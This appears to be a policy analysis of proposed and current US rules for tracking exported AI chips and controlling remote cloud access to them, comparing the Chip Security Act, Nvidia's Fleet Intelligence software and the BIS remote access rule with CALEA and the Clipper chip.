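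Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should, using Clipper as a warning. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the Chinese regulator's claim. In the magazine's view, Reber was also addressing American lawmakers, who had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The bill had made the regulator's accusation plausible, since members of Congress were openly asking for the location tracking that the regulator complained about.

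The episode is weak evidence that a mandate would drive customers away, as distrust of escrow helped drive them away from Clipper. Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, and American controls were keeping Nvidia's best products out of the country, so Nvidia would probably have lost most of the Chinese market even if nobody had proposed tracking. But the complaint does show that a foreign government can use such a proposal to justify a policy it wants for other reasons.

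### Whether other buyers could refuse

Instead of buying from Nvidia, a data centre company in Malaysia or Brazil can buy from AMD, rent from Google or Amazon, or perhaps now buy TPUs. These chips are all American designs, and a mandate for exported chips could cover them all. Buying from Huawei is the obvious way to avoid such a mandate, but few foreign companies appear to do so. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its ownership estimates assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because Epoch found no evidence of significant sales to anyone else. BIS has also discouraged foreign buyers by warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules.

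The shortage of chips weakens buyers further. DIGITIMES analyst Stella Weng expects the November rule to have no effect on Nvidia's sales in 2026, because demand exceeds supply so much that Nvidia can send the chips to someone else. Nvidia would therefore lose very little if a customer refused a tracking feature and gave up its place in the queue. Nvidia seems confident of this. In December 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its tracking software, although an industry group it belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

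The opposite argument is that a mandate would give foreign buyers and governments another reason to pay for an alternative, and would guarantee customers for Chinese designers while their chips were still inferior. China's recent history gives this some support. Once American chips became hard to get and Beijing discouraged their use, Chinese suppliers doubled their share of the market in a year. DIGITIMES also cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips, or about 5 per cent, because of the new export rule and the hyperscalers' growing use of their own designs.

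But Chinese buyers switched because they could no longer get the chips and because their government was ready to push them to switch. Buyers elsewhere who could still get Nvidia chips, with a location check added, would have much less reason to accept slower ones. Most of the other customers now leaving Nvidia are going to Google and Amazon, whose chips the US government can regulate just as easily.

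For the next few years, the shortage is probably the stronger force outside China, because Chinese designers are struggling to supply their own country and have few chips to export. But the shortage will not last forever, and Epoch AI puts the likely working life of an AI chip at three to six years. Companies that accept a tracked chip in 2027 because they have no choice will be replacing it in the early 2030s, when Huawei may have more to sell.

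## What do AI chip mandates require, and who pays for them?

The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced AI chips to have a check that can show whether they have reached a place where they are banned, such as China. The check could be software or an inspection, and chips inside the United States would be exempt. Neither the original bill of May 2025 nor an amended version of June 2026 pays companies for the work. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would impose its own check on some foreign customers.

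### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House bill, the *Chip Security Act*, in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, a check on where a chip is, in every advanced AI chip before export. Companies with an export licence would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

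The bill also gave Commerce a year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Commerce Secretary considered any of these mechanisms appropriate, companies would have had to build them in within another two years. The bill did not define these modification methods, but a remote command to disable a smuggled chip would fit the description.

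The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to approve a softer version, which made location verification one of several acceptable checks and gave Commerce a year to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, offers no evidence for it.

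On 28 June Huizenga drafted another version as an amendment to the defence bill. The committee had wanted checks that worked "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires checks only so far as they are consistent with recommendations that Commerce must first send to Congress. Commerce must recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American leadership in technology. A Secretary who disliked the policy could use those conditions to justify recommending very little.

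| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Ways to alter smuggled chips | Commerce must study them | Not on the list for study |
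| Waiver | None | Yes, on grounds of competitiveness and national security |
| Payment to companies | None | None, but Commerce must develop "incentives" |

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording for the chip bills in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

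Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Eastland reported the next day that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had changed very little. At that point negotiators had not released the final defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. Eastland's sources did not specify which earlier text they were comparing the bills with, so the June amendment is a useful but uncertain guide to the final wording.

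The defence bill is a much easier route than the one open to supporters of compulsory key recovery in 1997, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The 1997 proposal died when the House Rules Committee took no action. But chip bills can still be stopped at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got an earlier one, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

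### What counts as a check

If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to work to this timetable:

1. By 29 July 2027 it would tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose.
2. By 27 September 2027 it would publish draft rules.
3. By 31 December 2027 it would issue the final rule and start requiring the mechanisms.
4. By the end of 2028, and then every year until 2031, it would consider improvements. It could require companies to adopt them within two years of each assessment.

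The deadlines for the draft and the final rule are 95 days apart. CALEA's technical standard took more than seven years to settle, but the industry wrote the first version of that standard and the FBI had to appeal against it. Commerce would write this rule itself, after consulting companies and outside experts. The amendment also carries over section 1762 of the export control law, which exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules on challenging agencies in court. Chip companies would therefore find it harder than the telephone industry did to win delays through litigation.

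One acceptable mechanism is a periodic audit or inventory where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company that expected one could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Commerce could require unannounced visits in its rules.

A second option is an attestation, a formal statement that all the chips are accounted for. An American company or its subsidiary could make one if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. Commerce could also accept attestations from other organisations it judged reliable. This would suit a hyperscaler running its own data centre abroad, which might have to do little more than certify records it already keeps.

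The third is location verification by "ping". A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since the signal travels both ways, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer.

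A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another device sends the reply. Someone who copied the secret key that identifies the chip could have a computer near the server answer in its place. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can also cause the delay. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, but it would have to give them reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault.

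Commerce could approve other mechanisms and vary the requirements by region or company. For example, a neocloud in Malaysia might have to answer pings while a nearby American hyperscaler submitted attestations.

### Limits that are not quite bans

The June amendment lists things that it does not direct Commerce to do. Commerce need not require physical changes to hardware for location verification, or mechanisms that could hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a set area. Commerce also need not apply the requirements to chips in the United States, or to a manufacturer such as TSMC unless that manufacturer also designed the chips.

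These clauses prevent anyone from reading the Act as an order to install kill switches, but they do not forbid Commerce from requiring them under some other power. CALEA gave companies stronger protection because it barred law enforcement agencies from dictating any specific design.

The exemption for chips in the United States also leaves a gap, because someone could buy chips without the mechanism from an American dealer and smuggle them out. The mechanism would have to be added at export, but a smuggler would have no reason to add it. Designers could reduce the problem by choosing to ship the same software with every chip, much as software companies in the 1990s preferred to sell one version of a product at home and abroad.

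### The chip amendment beside CALEA

| Clause | CALEA, 1994 | Chip amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Carriers and the makers of their switches | Those who export or transfer AI chips for data centres, in categories that Commerce would clarify |
| Where it applies | Networks in the United States | Chips that go abroad or change hands there |
| What the feature must do | Isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police | Show whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
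| Who writes the technical rules | Industry bodies, subject to FCC review | Commerce, after consultation |
| Time to comply | Four years, with possible extensions | One year |
| Older equipment | Compliant until replaced, if the government did not pay to change it | Outside the rule until someone exports or transfers it |
| Public money for companies | $500 million | None |
| Way out | The FCC could excuse a carrier that could not reasonably comply | Commerce could waive any requirement |
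| Records | No duty to show compliance | Commerce could keep a register of chips, with their locations and users |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000 a day after a court order | Civil or criminal penalties under export law |

The register addresses one of CALEA's worst weaknesses, that officials did not know how many switches complied. Under the June text, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip, and could itself verify the chip's owner and location. But the amendment permits Commerce to do this without requiring it, so if the department kept no register, officials could know as little about chips as they did about switches.

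The chip waiver could suspend the requirements for the whole industry, whereas CALEA's exemptions applied to individual carriers. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export powers had failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would have to receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver took effect.

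A waiver would require all of these conditions to hold at once, and few Chinese chips are sold outside China, so a Secretary would struggle to justify one in the next few years. That could become easier if Huawei began exporting at scale. The Secretary would have to notify Congress but would not need its approval, so the industry would have good reason to focus its lobbying on the Secretary.

### Why the budget office did not count most of the cost

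The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to warn Congress when a bill would force businesses to spend more than a set amount, $214 million a year in 2026. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assessed the version the House committee approved in March.

CBO reasoned that exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence from BIS, with no legal presumption that they will get one. A new condition for getting or keeping a licence is therefore not a mandate under the 1995 Act, regardless of cost. CBO did find one mandate in the bill. Companies that help make, sell or transfer the chips, but do not need a licence themselves, must give Commerce information on request. CBO expected these companies to have the information already, so it estimated that the cost would be below the threshold.

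CBO left the cost of the checks out of its estimate because it regarded them as licence conditions. It classed the bill as a private-sector mandate "under threshold", but that does not mean it expected the checks to cost the industry less than $214 million a year.

The reasoning is sound for sales that need a licence, but the bill applies to chips sent to any foreign country. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that BIS's November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which suggests that not all of these sales needed one before. For an export that needs no licence, the security mechanism would be a new legal duty, a possibility CBO did not discuss.

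CBO's answer also depends on a legal definition that matters little to Nvidia. The Act would make the checks a condition of export, so the company would have no duty to build anything for American customers. But it could refuse to add the checks only by giving up foreign sales of its best chips, which gives the condition much of the force of a mandate for a company that sells worldwide.

The government's own costs would be small. CBO expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. None of that money would go to companies, and it is less than 3 per cent of the $500 million that Congress authorised for carriers under CALEA, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation.

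Companies would have to pay for the rest, though the amendment does not specify how they would split the cost. The chip designer would probably write the software, and the data centre's owner would install it and let the inspectors in. The cost may be modest compared with the industry's revenue. Nvidia's data centre business takes in about $430 billion a year, based on the quarter to October 2026. If Nvidia alone had to pay $214 million a year, that would be about 0.05% of that revenue. Carriers in 1994 faced a lasting obligation of unknown size and used their bargaining power to get public money. Chip designers can afford the work more easily than carriers could, and lawmakers have had less need to offer them money in return for their consent.

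### Easier exports as the reward

The "incentives" that Commerce must develop could include easier access to foreign markets. The department's first report would have to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips with security mechanisms, and the original bill referred to larger and more streamlined shipments to friendly countries. In 1996, the government similarly offered easier exports to companies that promised key recovery.

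The 1996 bargain rewarded companies once they had filed a plan, before they had delivered anything. The chip amendment would instead require companies to secure a chip before exporting it, and the easier terms would remain only a recommendation until someone acted on it.

Companies could also turn down the 1996 offer and keep exporting weaker encryption. A chip designer today could sell chips too weak to fall under the controls, but they would be of little use to customers who want to train large AI models. Buyers in 1996 could also easily get strong encryption from foreign suppliers, whereas today there are few foreign alternatives to advanced American chips outside China.

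The chip rules would also be harder to undo. The Clinton administration created and withdrew the key recovery condition by regulation within about three years. If Congress writes the chip requirement into law, then to undo it a later administration will need either a new law or the findings required for a waiver. That administration could still weaken the requirement quietly by accepting lax audits or not checking the answers.

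### How Nvidia's optional software became a requirement

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool can also use cryptography to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

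When the tool became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for a company to see all its chips in one place, spot faults and check the chips' integrity. Reports later described it as a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS.

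Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is only about 1.3 per cent of the 7.7 million that DIGITIMES' figures imply it will ship in 2026. The company did not say when the new requirement would start or exactly how it would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. Nvidia promised to continue visiting customers after delivery to check whether the chips were still there.

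A neocloud trying to hide its chips could presumably switch off Fleet Intelligence, since the program runs on the neocloud's own servers. Nvidia would notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but would have to find out why. The program can therefore more easily help detect smuggling than prevent it. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it, which is why BIS has separate rules on remote access.

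### Whether Nvidia acted voluntarily

No law required Nvidia to make customers use Fleet Intelligence. The neoclouds have much less choice than Nvidia while chips are scarce. Their requirement comes from a supplier instead of a government, but they could still lose their chips if they refuse.

Some companies that sell Nvidia's products see a benefit in the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for their chips. The companies that filed key recovery plans in 1996 reasoned similarly, accepting a feature to get permission to export. Rudometkin also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

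The threat of legislation probably explains much of the timing of Nvidia's announcement. The company made it on a Monday, the day before three House committees were due to question its chief executive, who was also due before the Senate Banking Committee that Thursday. Congressional leaders were deciding that week whether to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) presents Nvidia's measures as a response to lawmakers' growing scrutiny of whether it had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

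But Nvidia was also under pressure from existing export rules, which it had to follow whether or not Congress passed the bill. On 23 November Commerce had placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia had also introduced the software in 2025, before the hearings were expected, and customers could use it for ordinary maintenance. The threat of legislation seems to have affected who had to use the software more than whether Nvidia built it.

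Acting first may also help Nvidia influence the official rules. The June amendment requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and Fleet Intelligence will be an obvious candidate. Telephone companies gained a similar advantage by writing CALEA's first technical standard. But Nvidia's product also undermines the industry's earlier argument that tracking might be technically impossible.

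### Is the Clipper comparison fair?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, used Clipper to argue against built-in controls on chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued that a kill switch or backdoor would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He said Clipper had fundamental flaws, concentrated the risk in one place, and damaged users' confidence simply by giving the government access.

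The history supports only part of this. The flaw that Matt Blaze found did not help outsiders listen to calls, and distrust of escrow was only one reason so few people bought the devices. The history better supports Reber's point about concentrated risk. Cryptographers made the same argument against key recovery in 1997, and the Salt Typhoon attacks later showed that hackers target wiretap information.

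His argument also fits some proposals much better than others. The original Chip Security Act asked Commerce to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, and anyone who gained control of such a feature might be able to disable a hospital's computers or a rival's data centre. A location check does not let the government read a customer's data or disable a chip, so it is much less intrusive than Clipper, which was designed to let the government listen to calls.

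Supporters of the bill rely on this difference. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country so officials can tell where it goes. The findings in Huizenga's original bill go further, presenting security mechanisms as good for trade because they would help allies guard their equipment and could allow Washington to relax some export controls. The June amendment answered the most serious security objection by dropping the study of ways to modify smuggled chips and stating that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

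Reber objected to hardware backdoors but accepted optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence was acceptable by that standard in 2025. It is still software, and customers know it is there, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia can consistently oppose kill switches while requiring location checks, but it can no longer object to location checks on the ground that customers must be free to refuse them.

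The comparison with Clipper is weakest on whether people can avoid the technology without attracting suspicion. A criminal without a Clipper telephone didn't stand out, because hardly anyone else had one either. But if a chip fails to answer a required location check, the government has a reason to investigate, even if the smuggler has completely defeated the software. To use that clue, the government would need a reliable list of exported chips, which foreign intelligence services would also be interested in. The June amendment includes a request for public comments on how companies should share information securely, but no security standard for the list itself.

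## Can cloud providers be regulated as the carriers were?

The government could regulate cloud providers much as it regulated the carriers. A cloud provider keeps its chips, runs them for its customers and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas a chip designer loses most of that control when it sells a chip. But a provider can more easily tell how much computing a customer uses than what the customer uses it for. The rule now in force also depends on export law, so it covers data centres abroad but not those in the United States.

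### What a cloud provider controls

A company that needs AI chips for a few months can rent them like this:

1. It opens an account with a cloud provider and gives its name, contact details and a way to pay.
2. It orders a number of servers of a particular type.
3. The provider assigns it servers in a data centre, and the customer loads its data and programs over the internet.
4. The provider measures how long the customer uses the servers and sends a bill.
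5. When the contract ends, or the provider suspends the account, the customer loses access and the provider rents the servers to someone else.

A cloud provider knows whose account it is, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, because it needs this information to run its business. A carrier likewise knew the subscriber, the line and the length of a call. Nvidia, by contrast, has to make foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence to find out where its chips are after a sale.

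American law has treated cloud providers differently from telephone carriers. CALEA exempted information services, a category broad enough to include cloud computing. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets police with a warrant make an American cloud company hand over a customer's files, but it does not require the company to verify its customers' identities.

### Three large companies and many small ones

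Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon received 29 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. These shares add about 1,410 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the many smaller companies add little more. The total is close to the upper estimate of 1,430 for the seven regional telephone companies. But a cloud customer has more choice than a telephone subscriber had, because it can rent from a data centre in another city or country.

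Synergy's figures cover every kind of cloud service, including websites and office software. The market for rented AI chips is probably less concentrated, because neoclouds and other customers outside the hyperscalers accounted for 44 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Neoclouds include CoreWeave in the United States, Nebius in the Netherlands, Nscale in Britain, and many smaller companies in Asia and the Middle East.

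Cloud companies also rent from one another. CoreWeave's prospectus shows that 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. Microsoft could use the chips it rented or offer them to its own customers, so CoreWeave could not necessarily tell from its bills who was using them. A telephone call could also pass through several carriers, but each of them had duties under CALEA.

### Three attempts to control who rents AI chips

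| | Customer checks proposed in January 2024 | Remote access rule, November 2026 | AI Overwatch Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Sellers of advanced chips, and data centres abroad | Not clear before negotiators release the text |
| Main duty | Verify foreign customers and report some AI training | Get a licence before giving Chinese companies much computing power | Prevent Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely |
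| Who enforces it | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Probably the Commerce Department |
| Who pays | Cloud companies and resellers | Sellers and data centres | Probably the companies |
| Status | No final rule under the Biden administration | In force | In the agreed defence bill, which Congress had not passed |

### The customer checks of 2024

The 2024 proposal drew on two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In October 2023, President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

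The proposal would have required a cloud company to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, e-mail address, telephone number and internet addresses, to verify the customer's identity, and to certify to Commerce every year that its procedures worked. Its foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks. Commerce could also have barred or restricted service to particular foreign customers, or to customers from particular countries.

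Cloud companies already had most of these details, since they had to send bills. Verifying them would have been harder, because a customer can pay through a shell company and hide its internet address.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before President Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce still had a basis for the identity checks.

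### How the remote access rule works

By then, renting had become a way around the export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could lawfully rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Southeast Asian countries among the top importers of AI chips.

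The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close the gap. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Suppose that an Australian neocloud wants to buy 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

1. The seller must ask for records of how the neocloud checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them directly or indirectly.
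2. If the neocloud refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.
3. If the records show no problem, the seller can deliver the chips. It must warn the neocloud that it will need permission if it later rents too much computing power to Chinese companies.
4. If the neocloud then wants to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company, it must apply for a licence itself.

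The last duty falls on whoever has the chips, even a data centre that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that American companies running data centres abroad are not exempt from it. They are exempt from the separate licence requirement for shipments to Singapore and four other countries. Amazon could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would need a licence to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

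In return for that exemption, suppliers must send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report includes the product, the quantity, its computing power, the destination and everyone involved in the deal. Officials will therefore have a better record of these chips than they ever had of CALEA switches, though only in five countries.

The rule has a narrow exception for systems that only recommend products or other content to users, as online shops and social networks do. Data centres that were already renting above the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

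### How much computing the rule allows

BIS scores a chip by its "total processing performance", the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,832. A data centre needs a licence once Chinese companies together have access to more than 12 million points, which equals 758 H100s or five racks of a newer Nvidia system.

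President Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting a training run. A customer at the new limit who trained a model with 16-bit arithmetic would have:

*12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second*

Training software might achieve 40 per cent of that speed, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so the customer would need more than ten years to reach the Biden threshold. The new limit is therefore very strict if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad. But smaller amounts of computing are still useful for improving existing models or answering users' questions.

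A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of several data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts separate sites as one when a network lets them share work as a single system. Splitting a large training run between unconnected sites would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, though it would be much easier to split the work of answering users.

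The limit also does not cover chips in the United States. National Law Review notes that nobody has exported those chips, so the text of the rule does not reach a Chinese company that rents them from a US data centre. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check that customer's identity. CALEA, by contrast, applied to carriers inside the United States.

### Whether BIS has the power to regulate renting

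BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The new interim final rule gets around this advice by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips within the foreign country, even if nobody moves them.

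WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of this. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency clearer authority over remote use. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The request suggests that BIS once thought it needed more power, though an agency may also ask for a new law simply to avoid lawsuits.

BIS also says that some renting has been illegal since 2023. A rule from that year restricted chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now reads it as covering a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS guidance from May 2025, summarised by Mondaq, which described supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. If BIS had considered rentals of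 more than half of a data centre's computing power illegal in themselves, it would naturally have said so there.

How the government divided the work may also affect enforcement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to have the rule. If so, BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may have wanted it less than the agencies that wrote it.

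BIS has the power to punish cloud companies but has not always used it quickly. It did not restrict Megaspeed until November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. According to the report, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

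### What the AI Overwatch Act would add

The AI Overwatch Act began as a bill about chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The original version would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then stop the sale by passing a joint resolution.

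In November the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, revealed that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* also repeats a report that Nvidia had lobbied strongly against such limits. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose them, because data centres buy chips to serve their Chinese customers.

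Reports disagree about how far the revised bill goes. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on giving China remote access to them. Eastland reported three days later that the bill would block the sales for at least 18 months, and described the remote access provisions only as aimed at Chinese AI firms. The wording may have changed, or the permanent ban and the 18-month block may apply to different chips.

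A statutory ban would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority and would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a rule. It could also be less flexible than the current system, in which BIS considers each licence application separately and can allow a Chinese car company to rent chips for engineering work while refusing a military supplier.

### The case for using providers as intermediaries

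These measures all use cloud companies, at least partly, to keep computing power away from particular foreign customers. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues proposed a broader role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that providers should help governments enforce rules on powerful AI systems in four ways:

1. They would secure their data centres and the AI systems inside them.
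2. They would keep records that give officials a view of who is using large amounts of computing power.
3. They would verify that customers' activities comply with the rules.
4. They would act against customers who break the rules, for example by suspending their service.

In Lessig's terms, cloud companies would be regulable intermediaries.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have much of the information they would need and could get it without reading customers' data. From this information a provider could estimate how much computing a job had consumed, and whether it was a large training run or a finished model answering users. The first estimate is simple arithmetic:

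*operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time*

A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days and runs every chip at full speed can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that this customer has not reached 10²⁶. Telling training from other work takes more judgement. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks while they exchange data, whereas the work of answering users' queries rises and falls with the number of users.

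### What a provider cannot see

Hospitals, banks and AI developers trust cloud companies with confidential data, and many would leave a provider that read it. Some also encrypt their data so that the provider cannot read it even while the chips are processing it. A rule based on bills and patterns of use preserves this confidentiality. It resembles the part of CALEA that gave police access to dialled numbers. CALEA also did not require carriers to decrypt messages if they had no key.

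The same restraint limits what the rule can achieve. A provider can see that a customer trained something large, but not whether it was a chatbot, a weather model or a hacking tool. It also may not know who the model is for. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also required when a customer uses the computing to train or supply models for Chinese companies. If a Singaporean start-up trains a model for a Chinese client, the provider sees only the start-up's account and a large bill. It can ask about the client, but must largely rely on the answer.

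Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as extending beyond the direct customer to those behind it. A carrier under CALEA received a court order that identified the target, but a cloud company has to work out for itself which customers the government would object to.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

A customer who dislikes American rules can move to a foreign cloud company. A former congressman warns of this in a Townhall column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He fears that customers will now choose AI systems without American chips.

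This is a serious long-term warning, but switching immediately would be harder for a cloud customer than it was for a satellite buyer. The remote access rule applies wherever the chip is, so a French or Malaysian provider with Nvidia hardware must obey it too. To avoid the rule, the customer would need a provider with Chinese chips, and the column's figure of 572,000 accelerators shipped by Huawei in the first half of 2026 refers to shipments inside China. Chinese customers have the strongest reason to use Chinese chips, and Washington may accept that, since the rule is meant to keep those customers off American chips.

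The problem would be greater for rules that applied to everyone, such as the broader scheme Heim and colleagues propose. If only American providers had to verify what customers were doing, a developer could run the same job in a country without such rules and still use Nvidia chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that international cooperation would be essential.

Some of the largest AI developers do not need to rent computing power. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no independent provider could report on them, and Google would have to report on itself. CALEA had a similar gap because it exempted private networks, but these carried few of the calls that police wanted to tap. The gap would be larger for AI, because Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The government would have to regulate such companies directly as developers, which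 is feasible because they are few and easy to find.

### What the carriers had that cloud companies lack

The FCC already regulated the carriers when CALEA passed, and it could extend the law to new services. No American agency supervises cloud companies in this way. BIS has some power over a foreign data centre through the chips the centre has bought, but it has no general authority over how a cloud company in the United States runs its business.

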